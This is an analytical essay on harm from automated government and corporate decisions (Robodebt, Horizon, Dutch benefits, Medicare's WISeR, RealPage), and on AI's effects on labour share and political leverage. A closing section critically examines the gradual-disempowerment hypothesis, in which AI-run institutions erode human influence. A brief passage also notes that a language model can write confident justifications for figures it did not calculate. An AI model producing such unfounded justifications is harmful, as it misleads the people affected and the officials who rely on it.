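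Compensation has taken years. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), 69,000 people applied and the government recognised just over 43,000 as victims. They received more than €40,000 on average after a full assessment. About 19,000 have sought further compensation for losses such as a job or a house, and some 3,300 had been paid by March 2026. The government wants to make every remaining victim an offer by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling many of these claims completes about 300 a month and would need to reach 675.

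Compensation on this scale also needs simple rules, which lead to errors of their own. Every recognised victim gets at least €30,000. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven sources said the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If they are right, that is almost half of all the parents recognised. The ministry is not asking for the money back, which is surely wise, but the extra cases delayed help for people who had lost much more.

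### The Post Office: software as a witness

In the British Post Office scandal, the faulty record itself came from software. Subpostmasters run local branches as independent contractors, and from 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system developed by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for such shortfalls, and it investigated and prosecuted many of them itself, although it was also the party claiming the loss. LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports hundreds of wrongful convictions between 1999 and 2015, and many more people who covered the supposed losses from their own savings.

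English law made these cases harder to defend. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless there was evidence that it had not. Subpostmasters could rarely produce such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults. The presumption is dangerous when one side controls the machine and the other may go to prison, though it is sensible enough for a shop till that nobody disputes.

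The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, but at that pace many people would have waited years for an appeal, so in 2024 Parliament passed an Act quashing whole categories of convictions. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that 611 convictions were quashed under the Act. A further 174 people had not answered official letters asking about their convictions. A lawyer for the claimants said many were too frightened or distrustful to deal with the letters.

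By 30 September 2026 more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Postmasters without records still face some of the old difficulty in proving their case. The Department for Business and Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* sets out a new process for them, which requires evidence that a shortfall more likely than not occurred. Officials may accept less evidence than usual, which seems the minimum owed to postmasters whose records are gone.

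### Can nobody be blamed?

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sinks" for arrangements in which no person can be blamed for a decision or change it. Working Library's *The Unaccountability Machine* illustrates the idea with a hotel. An executive cuts the cleaning staff, and a guest arrives before the room is ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and the guest has no way to reach the executive. Davies also proposes a law, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it.

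Accountability here means a decision-maker's duty to give reasons to someone who can reverse the decision or impose a penalty. By that standard, Robodebt was an accountability sink for people who phoned about their debts, because the staff they reached could neither explain nor change the calculation. It was not a sink at higher levels, because ministers and department heads could have ended income averaging at any time. A minister eventually did so with an announcement.

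Senior people had assurances from others. Human Services told Social Services that it would not use averaging, Social Services certified that no new law was needed, and the Cabinet committee read a summary. After 2017 everybody could cite the Ombudsman. Davies's law would still hold Morrison accountable, because he could have changed the decision. The anti-corruption investigators asked whether he had been dishonest. Someone could conclude that he had not been and still think a minister should face consequences for a failure on this scale.

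The Dutch case comes closest to a true accountability sink. Officials said they were applying the law, judges upheld their reading of it, and parliament had wanted a hard line on fraud. The inquiry found all three at fault, and no one group had to bear much of the blame. The cabinet resigned, but Mark Rutte also led the next one, with the same four parties.

Davies's idea fits Horizon least well, because somebody had to decide to bring each prosecution. The blame also fell on subpostmasters rather than disappearing, though they had the least power to find or correct the fault. Similarly, the blame for Robodebt's bad arithmetic fell on people without payslips. The idea accounts well for complaints that never reach the top, but it explains less about the accusations institutions make against individuals, which did most of the damage in all three countries.

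### What the software did and what people chose

Robodebt comes close to testing how much the software mattered, because Human Services tried the parts separately. Before 2015 it matched data but investigated before claiming money, and it seems to have produced far fewer wrong debts. In the 2015 pilot, staff did the work by hand but still raised debts from employers' totals when people did not reply, so the unlawful rule came before the online system. Automation let the department apply that rule to hundreds of thousands of people, and it removed officers who might have noticed that a debt made no sense. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's view that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did".

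The rule survived because it suited the budget. The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Actual savings never reached that level, partly because the department had to hire large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries. A lawful version would have required Parliament to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received their benefits, which Holmes thought would certainly have met opposition there. Leaving averaging out of the proposal therefore also kept the question from elected representatives.

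Politics also mattered. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop", although the evidence before the Commission was that welfare fraud was tiny. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) uses this to argue that even a hand-written algorithm with no training data can reflect society's prejudices.

In the Dutch case, better software would have changed who came under suspicion, and a model that did not use nationality would have been fairer, but neither would have reduced a €10,000 demand to €250. Software was most to blame in the Horizon case, because without its faults there would have been no false shortfalls, but those faults do not explain why the prosecutions continued for 16 years.

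### What AI would change

None of the three scandals needed AI in the modern sense, apart perhaps from the Dutch risk model. More capable systems would first of all make accusations cheaper. An agency that looks only at its own budget will open a case when

*p* × *D* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the person owes money, *D* is the amount it would recover and *c* is the cost of the case. If a typical debt is $2,000 and an officer's review costs $200, a case is worth opening only when the chance is above 10%. If AI reduces the cost to $2, the threshold drops to 0.1%, and the agency breaks even while accusing 999 innocent people for every real debtor.

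The formula leaves out the time and worry of the 999. If the agency had to pay $300 to everyone it wrongly accused, its threshold would rise to about 13%, higher than it was with human reviewers. HMRC's compensation for the child benefit checks was far too small to have that effect. Robodebt's incentives were worse than the formula suggests, because the department also collected from people who owed nothing.

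AI would also make it easy to give reasons, which could help or harm. A notice that showed the calculation "$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight" would have let many recipients spot the mistake, and a language model could explain it plainly in the reader's own language. But a model can just as easily write a confident justification for a figure it did not calculate. People may then stop disputing the debt sooner, and officials may believe the justification too. The legal advice that Social Services gave the Ombudsman in 2017 cited no statute or case in support of averaging, but it helped keep the scheme going for more than two years.

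The best argument for AI here is that it makes errors easier to find. Software could track the share of debts that shrink or vanish once somebody produces payslips, and stop the scheme when that share gets too high. A language model could read every tribunal decision and report that members kept rejecting debts for the same reason. It could have gone through calls to the Horizon helpline and connected subpostmasters who each thought they were the only one having problems. It could also help people write appeals, which matters when appeals work but few people know how to make them.

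All of this would have helped only if the findings had reached somebody willing to act on them, and Human Services ignored the tribunal decisions it had. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that agencies open their rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government first said it would consider a legal framework and such a body. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) reports that a program now calculates Australians' aged-care support packages, and that the human assessor who enters the data cannot override it.

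Outside experts may also find the next faulty system harder to challenge. Robodebt's rule was so simple that a law professor and several tribunal members could show its flaw with ordinary arithmetic. AIhub points out that algorithms built from data behave much less predictably than those programmed by hand. To show that such a model produces wrong debts, a critic might need access to the model and thousands of case files, both of which the agency issuing the debts would hold.

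## Who gains when institutions automate

Robodebt continued despite years of warnings, partly because its expected savings suited the government's budget. In other cases of automation, a contractor may earn money each time it refuses a request, and landlords may collect higher rents because they share a pricing program. Across an economy, the owners of machines may receive a larger share of what everyone produces.

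### A contract that pays for refusals

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 or over and some disabled people. Original Medicare pays doctors for each treatment and has not required them to get approval first for most treatments. On 1 January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) introduced approval requests for 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections into the spine and implants that stimulate nerves. It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies, one for each state, use AI to help review the requests. A doctor can skip the request, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

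The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays these companies out of the savings. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company can earn money by refusing a request if the treatment does not meet Medicare's existing coverage rules and nobody later overturns the refusal. In outline:

payment = average regional spending on the treatment × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality adjustment

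The discount allows for savings that Medicare would have made anyway. CMS gives the example of a treatment for which its regional contractors used to deny 3% of claims, so it takes 3% off the saving. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the programme, puts the payment rate at up to 20%. But *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts it at up to 25% and quotes a warning from CMS's actuary that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

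For a treatment that costs $1,000 on average, with a 3% discount and a 20% rate, the company earns $194 for each refusal that stands and nothing for an approval.

CMS has several safeguards against needless refusals. Software alone may approve a request, but a clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company pays for handling these resubmissions and still gets only one payment, which it loses if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions, and it can withhold payments or remove a company from the programme. It pays less for slow or inaccurate work, although the records EFF obtained show that a low quality score reduces a company's payment by only 5–10%.

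To see how far these safeguards go, suppose a careful contractor correctly refuses 100 requests and earns $19,400. A careless one refuses the same 100 and another 100 that it should have approved. Doctors get half of the wrongful refusals overturned, and CMS cuts the company's payments by 10%, to $174.60 each. The careless contractor still collects $26,190 for the 150 refusals that stand, which is $6,790 more than the careful one, or about $68 for each wrongful refusal. The careless contractor comes out ahead only if the extra clinician reviews and resubmissions cost it less than that, and if CMS does not remove it.

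The profit comes entirely from the 50 wrongful refusals that nobody overturned. When a doctor gives up contesting a wrongful refusal, CMS's accounts show the same saving as if the care had been wasteful. Audits can catch these cases only if they include refusals that nobody contested.

CMS could avoid the problem by paying for the work of reviewing, as it does with the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims. But original Medicare also has a bias, because paying for each treatment rewards doctors for doing more of them. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, rose by nearly 700% in two years, and that the health department's inspector general saw major concerns about fraud. Some check on such spending is clearly reasonable, but refusals may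 not be the best one here. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* attributes most of the growth in spending on WISeR treatments to skin substitutes, and largely to their rising price, which advance approval does not affect. CMS has separately changed how it pays for them.

### WISeR's first results

Patients in the six states got less of the listed treatments in the first half of 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared these states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. They estimated that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other listed treatments by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that they found no significant change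 in treatments that did not need approval, so the approval requirement probably caused the drop. They could not tell whether patients had needed the care they did not get.

Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* gives quarterly figures in which the drop in injections shrank from about 21% to 9%, while the drop in the other treatments barely shrank, from 21% to 18%. If reviewers had only stopped unnecessary injections, the drop in injections should have lasted, so part of it probably came from delay and confusion.

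Many decisions were delayed. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies within the first three months. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters at all. CMS told Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington, that its "denial patterns" raised questions. The two companies whose replies are public mostly blamed the rushed start.

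Approval rates were low in at least two states. In Washington, a contractor that seems to be Virtix approved just 47% of the requests it decided up to 30 March, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*. In Texas, the initial approval rate was 62%, according to early data in National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). These rates do not show whether requests were refused because they were wasteful, lacked paperwork or were badly judged. Washington hospitals said in a survey cited by Senator Cantwell's office that refusals were often inconsistent with clinical criteria, but hospitals lose income from refusals, so they are not neutral either.

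Payment from savings does not explain everything the companies did. EFF found in the records that Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told CMS about a month before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. Innovaccer could earn nothing from those approvals.

Congress had little say in this at the start. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in 2026 that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. Hanson notes that the stopgap law funding the programme expires on 11 December, and that lawmakers could use the next spending bill to stop the programme.

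### What the nH Predict case has established

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, the alternative to original Medicare. The government pays them a set amount for each member, so they generally keep more when they spend less on care. UnitedHealth, the largest of them, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with past patients.

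Patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota in 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions to override doctors, even though patients won about 90% of their appeals, and that it counted on very few people appealing. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage and says its clinicians apply Medicare's rules. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts with members. He did not decide whether the allegations were true. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* expected UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool on 29 April 2026.

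If 90% of appeals against an insurer succeed, the share of all its refusals that were wrong may still be lower, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Suppose the insurer refuses 100,000 requests, 200 patients appeal and 180 of them win. It was wrong in those 180 cases, but nobody has checked the other 99,800.

The figure is also weak evidence about nH Predict in particular. A letter from Representative DelBene's office (2026) cites a report by the health department's inspector general, which found that 95% of refusals of post-hospital care across Medicare Advantage were overturned on appeal. That is a serious problem, but it may exist with or without this tool.

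The evidence about the insurers' motives is firmer. In October 2024 a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* reports the subcommittee's view that Medicare Advantage insurers were replacing medical judgement with "a calculation about financial gain". According to the think tank CEPR, CVS, which owns another large insurer, recorded at a March 2022 meeting that scaling back advance approval would cause losses "too large to move forward". This evidence shows that refusals were worth a lot of money to insurers, but not how many refusals software caused.

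### Landlords who share a pricing program

A tenant whose rent goes up may have no decision to appeal, and may not know that software was involved.

Suppose two landlords each own 100 similar flats and let 95 of them at $1,500 a month. If one landlord raises its rent to $1,550, it loses five tenants, four of whom move to the other landlord. Its monthly income falls from $142,500 to $139,500, so it has a good reason not to raise the rent alone. If both raise their rents to $1,550, tenants can't save money by switching between them, so each landlord loses only one tenant and its income rises to $145,700.

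But neither landlord can count on the other to raise its rent. A landlord that stays at $1,500 while its rival charges $1,550 fills 99 flats and collects $148,500. This temptation to undercut normally keeps rents down, so landlords who want to fix prices usually need an agreement and a way to enforce it.

Shared software can do part of that work. If both landlords give a program their private records of rents and empty flats, it can recommend $1,550 to each. The landlords do not have to speak to each other, only to accept the recommendation and expect their rival to usually do the same. The program can push rents up even if nobody designed it to fix prices, because it learns from data in which one landlord's rent increase succeeded when others had raised their rents too.

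In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states alleged that RealPage, a Texas company, collected competing landlords' private lease data, used it to recommend rents, and made the recommendations easier to accept than to reject. RealPage replied that landlords were free to ignore its recommendations and that rents had risen because of a housing shortage.

Two estimates of how much landlords' pricing software raises rents differ widely. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimated that coordination through the software added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected flat. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024), in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, put the average at $70 a month, or $3.8 billion for all affected renters in 2023. Both figures depend on a model of what rents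 would have been if landlords had competed, which nobody can observe. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that buildings with the software cut rents faster in a downturn, which helps fill empty flats.

In November 2025 RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which the company would train its models on private data only if it was at least 12 months old, and would accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage would pay no fine and admit no wrongdoing. In a separate class action by renters, more than two dozen landlords and other companies had agreed by then to pay over $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest apartment manager in the country. The settlements did not resolve whether using the software had been illegal.

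In Hayek's tin example, the price is useful because it reflects what many separate buyers and sellers know. A rent that one program recommends to competing landlords may partly reflect how much tenants will pay when they have no alternative.

### How a whole economy divides its income

WISeR and RealPage move money between particular groups, such as doctors and contractors or tenants and landlords. To study how automation could affect a whole country, economists often look at the labour share, the part of national income that goes to wages and other pay for work rather than to owners of capital.

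A standard model assumes that companies can replace workers with capital equally easily at every level of capital, which economists call constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity, σ, measures how strongly companies respond to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, companies use about σ% more capital per worker. When competition pays capital and labour what an extra unit of each adds to output, the model gives:

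capital income ÷ labour income = *b* × (*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here *K* is effective capital, *L* is labour and *b* is a constant. Effective capital counts quality as well as quantity, so it doubles if a company with one machine buys another or if the first becomes able to do twice as much.

If labour starts with 60% of income, capital income is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67 times labour income. The effect of a 32-fold rise in effective capital per worker then depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ is 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so the ratio of capital to labour income is multiplied by 32 to the power of 0.2, which is 2. The ratio rises to 1.33 and the labour share falls to 1 ÷ 2.33, or about 43%. If σ is 0.8, the exponent is −0.25, the ratio falls to 0.28 and the labour share rises to about 78%.

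The direction changes because adding capital has two opposite effects: there are more units to earn income, but each unit earns less. In a bakery where every oven needs a baker, once each baker has an oven, another oven is nearly worthless but another baker would be very valuable, so bakers can ask for higher pay. If the new ovens can also mix and shape the dough, they stay useful without extra bakers. In the numerical example, the return on each unit of capital falls to about 5% of its old level when σ is 0.8, but only to 24% when σ is 1.25. Since there are 32 times as many units, capital income grows 1.6-fold in the first case and 7.7-fold in the second.

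The same model also gives output and pay, as multiples of their starting levels:

| σ | Labour share | Output per worker | Pay per worker | Capital income per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 78% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 60% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.25 | 43% | 5.4 | 3.8 | 7.7 |

Average pay rises slightly more in the case where the labour share falls to 43% than in the one where it rises to 78%. A falling labour share therefore does not necessarily make workers poorer, though it leaves them with less relative to owners and perhaps with less political influence. Some workers could also lose a lot even when average pay rises.

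The model's predictions about pay are more optimistic than those of some other accounts of automation, because it keeps *b* fixed. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have argued that machines also take over tasks that people used to do, which changes *b*. Suppose workers do tasks that make up 60% of the economy's costs, and AI takes over a third of those tasks. If each task keeps its share of spending, the labour share falls to 40% even when σ is 1. Workers' total pay then falls unless output grows by at least half. New tasks for people can push the share back up, as they have in the past.

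Economists disagree about σ even for older kinds of capital. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman's *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) estimated it at about 1.25, but many other studies put it below 1. Those estimates come from buildings, vehicles and machines that mostly needed people to run them. An AI system that could do most office work alone would probably be a much closer substitute for an office worker than a computer was, so past estimates may be a poor guide to σ for AI.

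### What has happened to pay and jobs

The labour share has been falling in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that the worldwide share had fallen by 1.6 percentage points in twenty years.

AI cannot account for most of the fall in labour's share of income, since much of the US decline came well before large language models. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (David Autor and colleagues, 2020) linked the decline to the growth of very productive companies that spend a small part of their revenue on wages. The labour share of a typical company changed much less. AI could strengthen this pattern if large firms benefit more from it than small ones, even without any company replacing a worker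 with software.

More recent evidence, from employment data, suggests that AI may be affecting young workers. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed records from ADP, a large US payroll company, and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, puts employment in that group 19% below that of its peers.

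The 19% gap measures employment among these young people relative to their peers, not the share who lost their jobs. If employment among their peers had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would leave the exposed group at about 89. If it had grown to 125, the exposed group would be at about 101 and would not have shrunk. Companies can also create such a gap by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

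Other researchers have found little effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. It found that pay and hours had barely changed two years after chatbots became popular, even among heavy users. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had not shifted unusually fast since ChatGPT came out.

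These findings can all be true. A fall in hiring for a few occupations hardly shows up in figures for the whole workforce, and Danish employers may have adopted AI more slowly or in different ways. It is harder to tell whether AI caused the fall. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, just as language models were spreading. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues allowed for shocks that hit a whole company, but a company under pressure may still cut junior programmers before junior nurses for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing otherwise similar employers that adopted AI at different times would give more convincing evidence.

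AI can also help beginners who do get hired. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant solved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. Whether that raises their wages depends on how many agents the company still wants once each can do more.

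### Who owns the chips and the models

Much of the income from AI passes through a few companies. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI.

Data centres are less concentrated, but companies have replaced governments and universities as the main owners of the largest systems. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power in their data rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States had about three quarters of the total and China 15%. Their data covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power, so the exact shares are uncertain.

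Cost also limits the number of developers at the frontier. Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, if the most expensive run cost $100 million one year, its equivalent three years later would cost about $1.4 billion. Only a very rich company, or one with very rich backers, can afford this.

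But concentration does not by itself guarantee high profits. If several developers offer similar models, they have to compete on price, and much of the gain goes to their customers. Airlines, for example, have huge costs and few competitors on many routes, yet their profits are often poor. A supplier with no close rival can charge more, so the chip industry may keep more of the income from AI than the developers who buy its chips.

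### Do falling prices spread the gains?

There is a good historical argument that most of the benefit will go to users. William Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and consumers got nearly all the rest.

The price of using AI has fallen much faster than most prices. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5 on a broad exam cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of more than 280-fold. A small charity can now afford to summarise thousands of documents, which only a large organisation could do before.

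Open-weight models spread the technology further. Their developers publish the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, adapt it and keep private data in-house. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. Closed developers will find it hard to charge high prices for something customers can soon run themselves.

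This is strong evidence that consumers gain, but weaker evidence that workers do. The $0.07 buys what an old model can do, while companies that compete with one another may feel they have to pay for the newest. Open-weight models need chips to run, so chip suppliers profit whichever kind of model a company uses. A customer-support agent who saves a little on software but loses her job is much worse off. Nordhaus's figure compares innovators with everyone else, so we cannot tell from it which of the others gained.

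Cheap models could still help people deal with institutions that automate. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries for technology that could write requests for treatment, decide them, appeal against refusals and review the appeals, though a patent does not show that a company uses the technology. Doctors could use AI for the same paperwork, including the appeals they now skip as too time-consuming. In the WISeR example, the careless contractor earned more than the careful one because half of its 100 wrongful refusals stood. If doctors got all of them overturned, it would earn $17,460, less than the careful contractor's $19,400.

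## Whether people keep political leverage when institutions need less of their work

Automation may make workers easier to ignore, even if it makes them richer. A government that gets most of its money from a few AI companies has less to fear from a general strike than one that relies on income tax.

Kulveit and colleagues base their hypothesis of gradual disempowerment on this worry. The hypothesis is a forecast about AI more capable than today's, and it depends on several premises, some of which could be true and others false.

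### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. They argue that people keep these systems responsive through explicit control and, more importantly, through leverage. Someone who wants coffee can buy it because she has money, and she usually has money because somebody needs her work. Household spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so companies mostly produce what households will buy.

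States need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive. They add that authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in schooling for economic reasons, which helped both countries become democracies about two generations later. Even harmful ideologies have been limited by their need for followers, since a movement that ruins all its followers eventually has none left.

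It is hard to tell how much of people's good treatment comes from being needed, because every society so far has needed its people. The historical evidence for this link is also weaker than these examples suggest, since a state that needs people's cooperation may train them to cooperate instead of serving them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Agustina Paglayan's work on the origins of public schools, but she found that governments often expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts to teach obedience.

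### From replacement to lost influence

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgement too, and eventually nearly all mental work. Companies can copy a program in minutes and run it all night, and they pay no payroll tax or minimum wage for it. The change could come faster if people expect it. If students and employers think AI will soon do translation, fewer of them will invest in training translators.

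A company that has people check every decision pays more and moves more slowly than a rival that does not, so it loses customers even if its managers want to keep their staff. Kulveit and colleagues think states face similar competitive pressure from other states.

The premise that human involvement is a competitive handicap is convincing for a single company but weaker for a whole industry. Human involvement is a handicap only if it costs more than it is worth and rivals can avoid the cost. The law requires banks to pay for deposit insurance, for example, so none loses business to a bank that skips it. No legislature can impose such a requirement on every country, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could end up being the ones whose people have lost the most influence.

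The last step in the argument is that losses in one area cause losses in others. The tobacco industry used its money to shape laws and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same. Remedies can also move the problem to another area. If a state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can still buy goods such as coffee, but they rely for their income on a state that no longer depends on them.

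That is an important warning about redistribution, but it does not establish that influence will keep flowing in one direction. Kulveit and colleagues say that the links between the economy, the state and culture are neutral towards human interests, and their tobacco example also shows influence running the other way. Governments later taxed cigarettes and banned much of the advertising, and public opinion turned against smoking.

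Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities, which the researchers think could end in extinction.

### When a ruler concedes

A simple rule makes the central claim easier to examine. Suppose a ruler gives in to a public demand when

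*p* × *λ* × *Y* > *c*

where *Y* is the country's output, *λ* is the share of it that depends on citizens' cooperation, *p* is the chance that they withdraw that cooperation if the ruler refuses, and *c* is the cost of giving in.

Suppose *Y* is 100, *p* is 0.3 and *c* is 10. If *λ* is 0.6, the ruler's expected loss from refusing is 18, which is more than *c*, so the ruler concedes. If AI reduces *λ* to 0.2 while the people's demand and their readiness to strike stay the same, the expected loss falls to 6, and the ruler refuses.

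They could make up for this by becoming more likely to strike, but only up to a point:

| Share of output that depends on citizens (*λ*) | Chance of withdrawal needed (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | above 17% |
| 0.4 | above 25% |
| 0.2 | above 50% |
| 0.1 | no chance is high enough |

The rule also explains how a society can depend heavily on people and still treat them terribly. Slaveholders relied on enslaved people for most of what their estates produced, but used violence to keep *p* low.

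Among other simplifications, the rule treats output as fixed, but AI might triple it. With *Y* at 300 and *λ* at 0.2, the expected loss is 18 again. Whether the ruler then concedes depends on the demand. A fixed sum for winter heating still costs 10, but a fixed share of national income now costs 30.

A ruler can also choose repression. If breaking a strike costs 5 and a concession costs 10, the ruler will prefer to break the strike, even when *λ* is 0.6. The value of *λ* also does not show who has the leverage. At 0.2, everybody's work might still matter a little, or a few thousand power engineers might be able to stop the country and use that leverage mainly for themselves.

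Elections are the largest omission. Let *v* be the chance that refusing costs the ruler office, and *W* the value the ruler puts on staying there. The ruler then concedes when

*pλY* + *vW* > *c*

With *λ* at 0.2 and *W* at 50, a 10% chance of losing office raises the expected loss from 6 to 11, which is enough. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is about whether *v* would stay high after *λ* fell.

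### What oil states show

No country has replaced most of its workers with AI, but some governments have long relied on income that most of their citizens did little to produce. Political scientists call these rentier states, and the usual example is a government that sells oil, because the industry employs few people and the money can go straight to the treasury. If leverage matters as much as Kulveit and colleagues think, such governments should be less accountable than others.

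Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the question in his title on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He allowed for income, religion, past politics and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. A state that relied on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in the mid-1990s lost about 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 democracy scale because of its oil.

The effect was much larger in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, Ross estimated that a new oil field earning $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points after five years. With an average income of $8,000, the estimated drop was 0.16 points. Large discoveries had no discernible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

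Exports of food and other crops did not reduce democracy. This is what one would expect if political leverage came from work, because farming employs many more people for the same income.

But oil money can weaken democracy in other ways. A government can use it to keep taxes low, buy support or pay for more police, and oil-based growth may not bring the social changes that usually favour democracy. Ross found at least limited support for each of these explanations. Only the effect of low taxes closely resembles the argument about AI. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand accountable government, and heavy taxes there had caused revolts without bringing democracy.

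A bigger problem is that Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. One solution is to compare each country with its own past, which removes the influence of anything about the country that stays constant. When Ross did this as a check, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, a result he reported in a footnote.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made such comparisons over a much longer period, with some data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and many of their results suggested a benefit.

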